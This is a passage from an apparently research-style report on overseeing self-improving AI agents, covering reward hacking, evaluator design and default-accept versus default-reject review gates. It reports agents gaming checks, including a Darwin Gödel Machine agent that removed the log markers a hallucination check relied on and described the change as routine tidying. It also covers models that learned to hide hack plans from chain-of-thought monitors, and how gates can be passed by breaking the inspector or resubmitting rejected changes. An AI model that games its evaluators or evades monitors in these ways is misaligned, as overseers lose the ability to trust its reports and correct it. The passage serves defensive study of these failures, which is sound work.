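Some of these hacks would be obvious to anyone reading the code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that called the routine they were supposed to replace, and others that ran new code but didn't use its result. An inspector that reads the code could catch both, which is a good reason to use one alongside a benchmark. But if the inspector's verdict counts towards the reward, the agent is being optimised against the inspector as well as the benchmark.

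### Self-training without outside answers

A model that supplies its own reward is an extreme case, because its judge makes all the same mistakes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues trained models on mathematics questions without giving them the correct answers. Each model answered every question several times, and training rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority.

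At first, this raised accuracy surprisingly well, about as much as using the correct answers did, presumably because the majority was right often enough for agreement to be a useful signal. With longer training, the models became more and more consistent and then collapsed into giving the same answer to every question, which guarantees perfect agreement.

The early success matters as much as the collapse, because a short trial of a self-judging loop can look fine. Shafayat and colleagues could see the failure because they had the correct answers and checked accuracy separately. Stopping early helped, as did taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model, which the learner could not influence.

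### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its missing markers

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the evidence its evaluator relied on. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's context grew very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it described six passing tests that had never run.

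The researchers scored each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned up to one point per task for avoiding these hallucinations, and up to two if it also used tools in every call to the model. The harness put markers around genuine tool use, and a checking function searched for those markers in the model's own text. If they appeared there, the model was imitating a tool call.

Over 150 rounds, the best agent that did not evade the check, node 96, scored 1.67. It improved the logging of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting a tool result from the text if no tool had run. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the checking function looked for with a different log format, so the function could no longer detect hallucinations, although the model could still hallucinate as before.

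This was visible in the code but not in the score, and a greedy gate would have chosen node 114 over node 96. Zhang and colleagues published the modification that removed the markers. Its comments describe the change as a move to a structured format, which would look like routine tidying to a reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for.

Two precautions had failed. The agent's instructions prohibited changing the markers, and the researchers had hidden the checking function from it while it modified itself. Hiding the function did help, since hacking was more frequent when the agent could see it. But the agent still controlled the code that wrote the log, so it could disable the check without editing the function or knowing how it worked. A record of tool calls kept outside the agent would have prevented this particular hack.

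### Letting the evaluator change too

A fixed evaluator has a fixed set of flaws for an agent to find, and it stops being informative once most versions of the agent satisfy it. An evaluator that improves along with the agent might avoid both problems, but then a rising score could mean that the agent got better or that the evaluator got easier to satisfy. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to keep the score meaningful by changing the evaluator only at set moments.

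1. The system freezes the evaluator for a period called an epoch. During the epoch, the same evaluator scores every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the search also breeds new evaluators and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, these are papers with real accept or reject decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on the anchor. A tie keeps the old one.
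4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It rescores old agents when the search returns to them.
5. The next epoch begins. Epochs get longer as the search goes on, which limits the cost of rescoring.

Step 3 is a default-reject gate for evaluators. It cautiously compares them by the 5th percentile of their plausible accuracy, so an evaluator that was right on 8 of 10 examples scores about 0.53, while one that was right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73. If every accuracy estimate is within η of the truth, choosing the evaluator with the highest estimate can't lower the true accuracy by more than 2η.

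Erasing the old scores mattered a great deal. In a control run that kept them, the ranking of agents stayed almost the same after the evaluator was replaced, with a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

Within an epoch, a rising score means that the same frozen evaluator rates newer agents more highly. It doesn't rule out reward hacking, because an agent can still exploit that evaluator until the epoch ends. Scores from different epochs aren't comparable, and an unchanged agent's score may drop when a new epoch begins. Only results on the anchor can be compared over the whole run. Coding agents and evaluators have an anchor, but paper writers and proof writers don't, so Iacob and colleagues had a separate panel of models score the best writer from each epoch afterwards.

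### What the Red Queen results show

The results are most convincing for coding, where tests check the outcome. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the evolved agent, using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, solved 82.1% of held-out tasks. The best agent from a comparable search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%, and GPT-6 Astra in a standard harness solved 68.8%. The evolved agents' percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so the test set may have only 28 tasks, in which case the seven-point gap is two tasks. On Polyglot, an easier benchmark, the evolved agent solved 71.7% and the fixed-evaluator agent solved 69.9%.

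Tests played no part in judging the scientific papers. The table shows how often four model reviewers accepted them.

| Writer | Sakana reviewer | HyperAgents reviewer | Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the fixed-evaluator search | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% |
| Red Queen, at similar search cost | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% |
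| Red Queen, best of the full run | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% |

The Red Queen writers do better with every reviewer, so they haven't adapted to just one. The average still rises from 25.7% to 42.0%, at similar cost, when the Red Queen's own reviewer is left out. But the reviewers disagree widely about the same papers, and no human reviewed any of them. The experiment shows that the writers became better at satisfying model reviewers in general, but not whether the science improved.

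For proofs, which system scores higher depends on whether the Red Queen's own grader is counted. Three graders, including that one, marked each proof out of 7, and the best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built pipeline. Without the Red Queen's grader, the Red Queen prover averages 4.03 and the hand-built pipeline 4.08. If the three graders counted equally, the Red Queen's grader must have given its own system's prover about 4.9 and the hand-built pipeline about 4.1.

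There are two plausible explanations. This grader agreed with human marks better than the other graders did, so its scores may reflect real merit. Alternatively, the prover may have adapted to the kind of grader that guided its search. The hand-built pipeline earned full marks on 55.0% of proofs, against 48.3%, which slightly favours the second explanation. But the standard errors on the averages are about 0.4, so chance could explain the overall difference.

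The anchor also has a weakness, because it measures an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of examples while the agent keeps producing new ones. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this kind of leniency, the Red Queen system collected the machine-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them.

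The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of the machine-written ones, with an accuracy of 80% on the human papers. Half of the human papers had actually been accepted, which implies that the reviewer accepted about 62% of those (TPR) and rejected about 98% of the rest (TNR). Its acceptance rates for the two groups therefore became similar partly because it became very strict. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked.

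Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor keeps the evaluation from drifting but limits it to what the anchor can measure. They want to add other objectives and keep the anchor as a guardrail. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's July 2026 announcement of the work, calls it preliminary and says longer searches are needed.

### AIDE²: less hacking from a self-improving agent

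An agent can improve itself without reward hacking more often. Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, ran a system called AIDE² for eight days, during which it rewrote a research agent's code 99 times. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% in the original agent to 32% in the final one. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, had a rate of 39%.

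In AIDE²'s inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system grades each new version on private data that the research agent never sees, and keeps it only if it beats the best grade so far. It kept seven of the 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The research agent also improved on benchmarks not used for selection. On ALE-Bench, for instance, its score rose from 1,536 to 1,790, while the production agent scored 1,511.

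To measure hacking, the researchers used GPU kernel optimisation, a type of task that AIDE² had not been selected on. Each agent tried to make kernels faster and saw only their speed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of three small neural networks. They counted a case as hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost over half of that speedup in real training or crashed. This method didn't require a model or person to judge whether the agent meant to cheat.

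This measure is objective, but broad and fairly noisy. A legitimate kernel that works badly inside a larger program counts as a hack. An agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer apparent speedups, because a kernel with no speedup in isolation can't count as a hack. There were 38 cases, so the percentages correspond to 21 cases for the original agent, 12 for the final one and 15 for the production agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the three-case difference between the final and production agents could easily be chance.

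Earlier reports gave higher numbers. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a company blog post from July, reports that the rate fell from 63% to 34%, with 42% for the production agent. Those figures would be 24, 13 and 16 cases out of 38, so the change between the July post and the September paper may be five cases. The September paper is the better source, and both show the same trend.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Noqta credits three defences that AIDE² invented for itself: instructions against overfitting, a guard on the output, and a rule for discounting suspiciously high scores. But when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the discounting rule on their test runs, they found it had never changed which candidate the agent chose. The guard only catches code that is almost empty. The instructions, which remind the model that hidden data will decide its score, could well have helped, but the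 experiment can't show which rewrites were responsible.

AIDE² is consistent with the finding that longer optimisation produces more hacking. Every version of the agent had the same 20 steps on each kernel task, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the agent, not of searching longer. During self-improvement, a rewrite that encouraged hacks of the public score would have gained nothing from them on the private data. Selection therefore favoured agents whose results held up on the private data, and this tendency apparently carried over to kernels. Because the grade came from running code on that data, the result is weak evidence about agents graded by a model's opinion.

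One of the accepted rewrites also altered the evaluation. A scoring script crashed on all its test cases if any one of them failed, and AIDE² added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluator instead of exploiting it. The repair was useful, but the crashes were presumably lowering the agent's score, so an agent optimising only for its score could have made the same change. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect how its own tests ran, and a later patch might exploit the evaluator.

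### Hidden tests and protected evaluators

Hiding the test data is the best-supported defence. Zhou and colleagues observe that developers may use the same coding tasks to write an update, choose between candidates and report the final result, which can make adaptation to an evaluator look like general progress. Using separate tasks for each purpose prevents this mistake. Anthropic's study of automated researchers, published on its Alignment Science Blog, reports results only on held-out data and also tests on data of a different kind. For mathematics, the agents work with one large collection of problems, and the final test uses questions from the AIME competition. The researchers also removed patterns from the data that an agent could exploit.

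Hidden data loses some of its value each time a gate uses it. The research agent in AIDE² never saw the private data, but the outer loop compared up to 100 versions by their grades on it, so some of the measured gain may be luck. The tests on outside benchmarks are therefore more trustworthy.

The agent should also be unable to edit its evaluator or anything the evaluator depends on. Robeyns and colleagues' self-improving agent could rewrite its overseer's code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their own logs. In the Red Queen system, agents can edit the reviewers' code, but each reviewer is frozen while it is in use, and they cannot edit the code that runs the search and records the scores.

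*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into the software that runs an agent. Whoever creates an effect can't also authorise it. An agent may edit a build script, for example, but only a person can approve it for use. The approval applies to the exact bytes that the person read, so any later edit cancels it. The agent's permissions file and action log are out of its reach, and a second model with no tools of its own reviews any risky action the agent proposes.

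L3M controls permissions and doesn't score changes, but the same rule would have protected the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The rule wouldn't improve the inspector's judgment. An agent with no access to its reviewer can still learn from the verdicts what the reviewer approves, as LM2LM's proposer did.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Some models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through the problem before they answer. OpenAI's stated practice, as of September 2026, is not to show the chain of thought to its automated graders during reinforcement learning, even though it can reveal a hack that the answer conceals.

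Training an agent on a grader's verdict changes whatever the grader can see. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when training penalised a model for planning a hack in its chain of thought, the model could learn to leave out the plan and keep hacking, so the penalty mostly removed the evidence. If the reward ignores the chain of thought, a separate monitor is more likely to find truthful reasoning there.

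But with this approach, a grader that sees only the answer will reward some hacks that the reasoning would have exposed. The approach also works only if the monitor's findings aren't used in the reward. A developer who uses them to decide which version of an agent to keep is again selecting for agents that the monitor doesn't flag, though over far fewer trials than in reinforcement learning.

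## What does a default-accept rule do to the quality of oversight?

An inspector's TPR and TNR describe only the verdicts it gives. If it gives no verdict, or gives one that the gate can't parse, a default-accept gate keeps the change even though nobody has approved it. The damage depends more on which changes are accepted this way than on how often it happens.

### Four ways to accept by default

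Default acceptance takes four forms, and one system can contain several of them.

- The gate keeps a change unless the inspector objects, so doubt counts as approval.
- The gate keeps a change when the inspector crashes, times out or returns something unreadable.
- The inspector approves a change because its rubric, the list of criteria it applies, contains nothing that fits the change.
- The agent can resubmit a rejected change until the inspector approves it.

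If an inspector finds nothing to check in a change, or gives in on the fourth submission, it still returns an ordinary approval, so a default-reject gate will also accept the change.

"Accept unless rejected" and "reject unless approved" lead to the same decisions if every verdict arrives and is a plain yes or no. They differ when a verdict is missing or takes any other form, and a single line of code can determine which rule applies. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 popular open-source agents, including a research agent called STORM. STORM asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code then checks only whether the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers with a lower-case "no" or refuses to answer.

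### When the inspector fails

Software engineers call a check "fail-open" if it lets things through when it breaks. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check that fails open. It prompts a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy, and the model can allow the action, deny it or refer it to the user. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code allows the action. Two later checks would block the action if the safety check reported an error, but it reports an ordinary approval instead.

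Weng and colleagues found 146 cases of fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 agents. They checked 496 places where an agent calls a language model against a separately written list of what the code there should guarantee. The cases mostly involved checks on an agent's ordinary work, not gates on changes to the agent itself, but the same habits could easily carry over to those gates.

Failing open rarely made an attack possible. The code around 23 of the 146 cases was vulnerable to an attacker or a model error, and fixing the fail-open handling would have limited the attack in one case and stopped it in none. However, Weng and colleagues excluded problems that only made an agent's work worse, and such problems matter a great deal for a self-modifying agent.

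*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that promoted a broken LLM judge. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the loop was meant to improve it by rewriting its instructions and keeping whichever version came closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate promoted the empty rubric, a mistake that a person found later.

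The default in that prototype was a middling score, not an approval, and nobody had thought of it as part of the gate. A parser can also create a default by accident. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a judging program that searched each reply for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". The researchers noticed because a very small model got a perfect score on trivia questions, with 190 answers marked correct and none incorrect. Counting how often each verdict occurs is an easy way to catch such bugs.

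*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that model judges sometimes returned correctly formatted but empty replies, which are harder to notice because they cause no software error. A gate that searched such a reply for objections would find none and keep the change.

### When there is nothing to check

In one AI safety project, a researcher who read thirty cases by hand found that a model judge had passed an answer it described as failing to address the question. The judge's guidelines were to look for false claims about a particular subject. The judge noted that the answer discussed a different subject, but passed it because it contained no claims about the right one.

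The judge followed its guidelines correctly, so a more accurate model might well have done the same. A new rule against off-topic answers would fix this case but not other unanticipated ones. A third verdict, "the criteria don't apply", would at least stop the judge from recording such cases as approvals.

A reassuring document can have a similar effect, even when the same prompt contains evidence against it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards, including some that newer standards had replaced. The judges always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements, but the researchers had deleted half of the record's entries. For a deleted entry, the line wrongly described the old standard as still in force. The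 table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations with deleted entries each judge caught.

| Judge | With the documents alone | With the incomplete record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

In most of the misses, the judge raised no objection of any kind. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't solve the problem. Telling the judges that the record was incomplete or unverified restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid.

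Shah and colleagues tested citations, so applying their findings to self-modifying agents is partly guesswork. But developers often give an inspector a test report or a list of protected files alongside the change. If the tests don't cover the change, or the list leaves out a file, the inspector may approve a change it would have flagged without the report or list.

### How many bad changes get through

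The effect of missing verdicts is easy to calculate. Let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad. Let *m* be the share of bad changes whose verdict goes missing, and *k* the same share for good changes. The default *d* is 1 if the gate accepts changes without a verdict and 0 if it rejects them. TPR and TNR now apply only to the verdicts that arrive. As a share of all proposals, the gate keeps:

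bad changes: *B* = *b*[(1 − *m*)(1 − TNR) + *md*]

good changes: *G* = (1 − *b*)[(1 − *k*)TPR + *kd*]

The share of kept changes that are bad is *B*/(*B* + *G*).

Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals, 40 of them bad, and its inspector approves 96% of the good ones (TPR 0.96) and rejects 25% of the bad ones (TNR 0.25). These are roughly the rates of the lenient judges in the study by Jain and colleagues. If every verdict arrives, the gate accepts 30 of the 40 bad proposals. The table compares this with two cases in which about 19 of the 200 verdicts go missing.

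| Missing verdicts | Default | Bad changes kept | Good changes kept | Bad share of kept changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 30 | 154 | 16.3% |
| 40% of bad, 2% of good | Accept | 34 | 154 | 18.1% |
| | Reject | 18 | 151 | 10.7% |
| 9.7% of both | Accept | 31 | 154 | 16.7% |
| | Reject | 27 | 139 | 16.3% |

The number of proposals, the share of bad ones, and the 40% and 2% are invented. The 9.7% is the rate of missing verdicts in the study by Jain and colleagues. The calculation also assumes that the inspector's accuracy doesn't depend on how many verdicts go missing.

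When verdicts are missing mainly for bad changes, rejecting by default keeps out 16 more bad changes than accepting by default and loses only about three more good ones. When verdicts are missing at random, rejecting by default keeps out about four more bad changes and loses about 15 more good ones. The share of accepted changes that are bad then stays at 16.3%, the same as when every verdict is present, because discarding changes at random doesn't affect the average quality of the rest. The total number of missing verdicts is almost the same in both cases, so a developer who knows only that number can't tell which default is better.

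In the first pattern of missing verdicts, about 83% of the changes without a verdict are bad, compared with about half of those the inspector rejects. A missing verdict is therefore a stronger sign of a bad change than a rejection, which is why a default-reject gate keeps fewer bad changes when some verdicts are missing than when they all arrive.

The default matters more when the inspector is good. With a TNR of 0.25, the inspector misses most bad changes anyway, so accepting by default raises the number kept only from 30 to 34. With a TNR of 0.90, the gate would keep four bad changes if every verdict were present. If 40% of the verdicts on bad changes were missing, a default-accept gate would keep about 18 and a default-reject gate about two. A developer who switched to a much better inspector but kept the default-accept rule could lose most of the benefit.

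### Which verdicts go missing?

Some failures, such as network outages, are unrelated to the change under review, so they affect good and bad changes alike. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about 18,000 of 193,000 verdicts were missing, often because of formatting errors. Judges wrote "line 3" where the software expected "3", misquoted the comment they were judging, or invented labels such as "partially valid". Larger models generally made fewer of these mistakes.

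Other failures depend on the item being judged. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, while another judge's almost never were. The researchers found no group of prompts where the failures were concentrated, but some items must have caused far more failures than others. Most items had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten, whereas only about 27% would have if 24% of calls had failed at random.

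That study attributes the problem partly to a limit on reply length. A judge that writes its reasons first may run out of room before it reaches a verdict, and a bad change could give it more to write about. Refusals can also depend on content, because the company that runs the model may block replies about material that looks dangerous. *JudgeSense* (2026) counts refusals separately from malformed replies and measures how often an equivalent wording of the same question changes whether the judge answers. Harmless and harmful changes to security code could both trigger refusals, and no study here measured missing verdicts separately for good and bad changes to an agent.

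Restricting the judge's output to a fixed format and retrying failed calls remove most of the random failures. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a fixed format made at least 99.8% of verdicts valid for every judge on every benchmark. If 9.7% of calls fail independently, fewer than one change in 1,000 will still lack a verdict after three calls. The remaining failures are then more likely to be caused by the change itself, and accepting by default is most dangerous in those cases.

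Selection could make the problem worse, because a gate that accepts on error favours any change that breaks the inspector, much as Wahi's prototype favoured the empty rubric. An overlong diff or an oddly formatted description might be enough to break it. A default-reject gate removes this advantage because it rejects any change that breaks the inspector.

### Trying again until it passes

The previous section described how quickly repeated attempts can get a bad change past an inspector with a TNR of 0.70. Raising the TNR to 0.90, far above any of the judges in the study by Jain and colleagues, still leaves a large opening. If each verdict is independent, the chance that a bad change passes within five submissions is:

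1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

To keep the chance of accepting a bad change within five submissions down to 10%, the inspector would need a true negative rate (TNR) of almost 0.98. Combining retries with acceptance on error is worse than either alone. If the inspector has a TNR of 0.9, but 10% of verdicts go missing and the gate treats them as approvals, each bad submission has a 19% chance of being accepted, and the chance over five rises from 41% to 65%.

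These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, allows three attempts and restores the last good version of the prompt if all of them fail. The model that writes the changes keeps the earlier objections in memory, which makes its revisions more efficient. But Wahi warns that a change approved on the third attempt may be a real improvement or may only be better tailored to the teacher, PROCTOR's name for the model that reviews changes.

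PROCTOR adds two checks to the teacher's approval. Ordinary code checks each change first, and the teacher can't overrule its rejections. After applying a change, the system reruns the test cases and reverses the change if fewer pass. In about fifty rounds, it reversed six changes that the teacher had approved, one of which had cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These reversals show that the teacher's approval is a weak guarantee on its own, but they don't show that retries were to blame.

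Banning retries would also block some good changes. An inspector that approves only 60% of good changes on each attempt would pass about 94% of them within three independent attempts. A developer could keep this benefit of retries and reduce the risk by logging every attempt and sending later ones to a different inspector, or by requiring a new test. A gate that receives only the latest verdict can't treat a fifth attempt differently from a first.

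### Votes and vetoes

A gate with several inspectors needs a rule for combining their votes, and each rule contains a default for missing votes. Jain and colleagues compared three rules for their 14 judges of programming advice. They used each rule to estimate the share of valid comments from each of the six models whose comments people had labelled, and scored the rule by its largest error.

| Rule | Keeps a comment if | A missing vote counts | Largest error with 9.7% of votes missing | Largest error with 3.5% missing |
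|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | At least 8 judges call it valid | Against the comment | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Supermajority | At least 10 judges call it valid | Against the comment | Worse than the veto | Slightly worse than the veto |
| Four-vote veto | Fewer than 4 judges call it invalid | For the comment | Little different from the next column | 2.8% |

The researchers reduced the missing votes from 9.7% to 3.5% by matching misquoted comments and standardising labels and line numbers.

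The majority rule's improvement after this repair suggests that many judges' votes were missing on the same comments. If each judge approved 96% of good comments, 9.7% of votes vanished at random, and the votes were independent, only about one good comment in 1,000 would lose its majority, far too few to explain a fall of ten points. The judges may have failed on the same comments because one model wrote its comments in a format that was hard for them to reproduce.

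If all 14 votes arrive, a four-vote veto is the same as requiring at least 11 approvals, which is close to the supermajority rule. The two rules behave differently mainly because they count missing votes differently. The veto counts a missing vote as no objection, while the supermajority rule in effect counts it as an objection. Since about 92.5% of the comments were valid, the veto's default was usually the correct one.

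A default-accept rule performed best in this study, but performance was measured by whether the total was right, not whether individual decisions were. The veto had a true positive rate of 95.5% and a true negative rate of 30.9%. If 92.5% of comments were valid, it would approve about 93.5%, only one percentage point too many, because most of its false acceptances and false rejections cancel out in the total. But it would still accept more than two-thirds of the invalid comments. A gate on a self-modifying agent has to judge individual changes correctly, because wrongly rejecting a good change does not make up for accepting a bad one.

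The veto's TNR was at least better than the majority rule's 19.2%. A stricter veto would catch more invalid comments but also reject many more valid ones. If a single objection were enough, the rule would reject up to about 74% of the invalid comments, because all 14 judges missed the other 26%. It would also reject up to 42% of the valid ones, because all 14 judges approved only 58%. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four votes by comparing thresholds against human labels, and a different panel or task would need its own labels.

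*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about single reviewers. It compared rules for when a reviewer's recommendation can replace an agent's decision, using two models in two artificial settings, and no rule was best for every model and setting. Giving the reviewer an explicit list of possible actions stopped one model from turning right decisions into wrong ones, but it also passed up useful corrections. Even with the list, the other model still turned some right decisions into wrong ones. A developer therefore has to test the reviewer and the rule together.

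### Fail-safe defaults and the case for failing open

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out a computer security principle they called fail-safe defaults. A system should deny access unless it has a reason to grant it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

Part of the argument is that designers of a large system will overlook something, and it is safer if the system forbids whatever they overlook. The other part is that mistakes are easier to discover in a default-deny system. If a fault there locks out a legitimate user, the user complains and someone fixes it, but normal use may never reveal a fault that lets an intruder into a default-allow system.

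The first part applies directly to self-modifying agents, whose developers can't list every harmful change in advance. The second part applies less well, because nobody complains when a gate discards a good change. People would soon notice an inspector that rejected everything, since the agent would stop changing, but they might not notice for months if it rejected a third of good changes. Someone therefore needs to review a sample of a default-reject gate's rejections as well as its approvals.

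*Fail-Open LLM Architecture*, by A3E Ecosystem, argues the opposite for systems in which one model reviews another's decisions. If the reviewer is unavailable, the article says, the system should log a warning and use the first model's decision. It cites a four-hour OpenAI outage in December 2024 and argues that a system that blocks on errors is only as reliable as its weaker model. Its example code stops calling the reviewer after five failures and tries again a minute later, so that the system doesn't keep waiting for a reviewer that is down.

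A3E Ecosystem makes exceptions for moving money, where it wants fixed rules to block suspicious payments, and for regulated output such as medical advice, where it wants a person to review errors. It also recommends tracking how often decisions go through without a review and treating anything above 5% as a warning. The company sells systems built this way and offers no measurements of how much harm the errors they let through cause. Its example code acts only on the exact words "reject" and "adjust", so if a reviewer answered "rejected", the code would approve the decision without triggering the warning or counting it toward the 5%.

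Failing open has another use in experiments. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests gates, written in ordinary code, that check an agent's actions against company policies. If a gate crashes, it records the error and allows the action, so that bugs in the gate don't block legitimate work. This is reasonable if crashes are mostly unrelated to whether an action is allowed, but less so if unusual actions cause the crashes.

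Whether to fail open depends on the cost of each mistake. Let π be the probability that a change without a verdict is bad. Let *L* be the loss from keeping a bad change, and *D* the loss from delaying or discarding a good one. Accepting by default is better if:

π*L* < (1 − π)*D*

In the example where verdicts went missing mainly for bad changes, π was 83%, so accepting would make sense only if *D* were more than five times *L*. When verdicts go missing at random, π is the share of all proposals that are bad. That was 20% in the example, so accepting would make sense if *D* were more than a quarter of *L*. The share may be high for a self-modifying agent that has already found the easy improvements. AIDE², for instance, kept only seven of its 99 rewrites.

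The biggest difference between A3E Ecosystem's case and a self-modifying agent's is how much harm a delay does. If a customer-service system blocks a reply, the customer gets nothing, but if a gate blocks a change to an agent, the previous version keeps working and the agent can usually wait an hour for the inspector to recover. Delay matters more if the change repairs a fault that is doing harm now, or if the inspector is often unavailable and the agent can't continue without it.

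A bad change does less harm if someone can find it and undo it. A default-accept gate may be acceptable for a note that the agent can delete after the next test, provided the system marks the note as unreviewed and checks it later. Such a gate is much harder to justify for an update to the weights, a change to the proposer, or a change that lets the agent act on the outside world.

A system can treat a missing verdict as a third outcome, separate from approval and rejection. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a testing system in which a network outage once produced 109 false failures. The system now records such cases as "inconclusive". For a self-modifying agent, this would mean keeping the old version, holding the change and asking the inspector again. The gate still blocks the change by default until the inspector gives a verdict, but the agent doesn't mistake a network fault for evidence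 that its idea was bad. If the inspector keeps failing on the same change, a person should review that change, especially if it is a repair to the inspector.

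## What do model reviewers decide in practice today, and what is their default?

Companies that use language models as reviewers have published a lot about how their systems decide, but much less about how often they are wrong. These systems mostly check ordinary software, not changes an agent makes to itself, but they still show which defaults developers choose when the code is their own and engineers are waiting to ship it.

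### A gate that leans towards approval

The most detailed account is Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has run its system on tens of thousands of merge requests, which are proposals to change a shared codebase. Each request goes to up to seven specialist reviewers, which check security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, compliance with the company's engineering rules, and whether the instruction files for coding agents are up to date.

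Every finding has one of three labels. "Critical" means the problem would cause an outage or let an attacker in, "warning" means a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and "suggestion" means an improvement worth considering. A coordinator, which usually runs on a stronger model than the specialists, merges duplicates, drops findings it classifies as speculative or wrong, and makes the decision.

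| What remains after the coordinator's check | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | The system approves the change |
| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | The system approves the change |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approved with comments | The system approves the change |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | The system withdraws any approval it gave earlier |
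| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Significant concerns | The system blocks the merge |

Cloudflare says it deliberately biased the system towards approval, so a lone warning in an otherwise clean change leads to an approval with a comment. A warning describes a concrete risk, so this gate approves changes despite moderate doubt. A change with several warnings can lose the system's approval without being blocked, and whether it can still be merged presumably depends on what other approvals the repository requires. A later post, *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, describes a stricter rule for the company's engineering standards. If a change breaks a mandatory requirement in an enforced standard, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the merge.

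Some changes get little or no review. The system removes lock files, which record the exact versions of outside packages, before the models see the change. Changes of ten lines or fewer usually get one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, although any change to a security-sensitive file gets the full set of reviewers. The lighter review saves money on typo fixes, but a one-line edit to an agent's harness could get it too.

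Cloudflare gives each specialist reviewer five minutes to finish, or ten for code quality, and gives the whole group 25 minutes. The system stops any session that produces no output for 60 seconds and records an error. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to the previous generation, for example from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6. It doesn't switch when a change is too long for the model to read, because the replacement would have the same limit.

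Cloudflare doesn't say what the coordinator decides if a specialist never reports. If it judged only the findings it had, a missing security report would have the same effect as a clean one, and very long changes would be more likely to get through this way. Engineers also often cancelled reviews before a verdict, mistaking a model that was still thinking for a hung job, until Cloudflare added a progress message every 30 seconds.

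Engineers can override the system. A human reviewer who comments "break glass" forces an approval regardless of what the models found. A developer can also reply "won't fix" or "acknowledged" to a finding, and the system then treats it as resolved. If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinator reads the reasons and either accepts them or replies with a counterargument. These rules may be reasonable for engineers who are accountable for their own code, but a self-modifying agent that could write those replies could dismiss objections to its own changes.

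Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's review system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. Engineers used the "break glass" override 288 times, or on 0.6% of requests. Cloudflare says it is proudest of this figure, but the rate is a poor measure of false rejections. Most requests probably never faced a block, and engineers who faced a mistaken one could dismiss the finding or rewrite working code to satisfy the reviewer. The number of blocked requests would be a better denominator, but Cloudflare doesn't give it.

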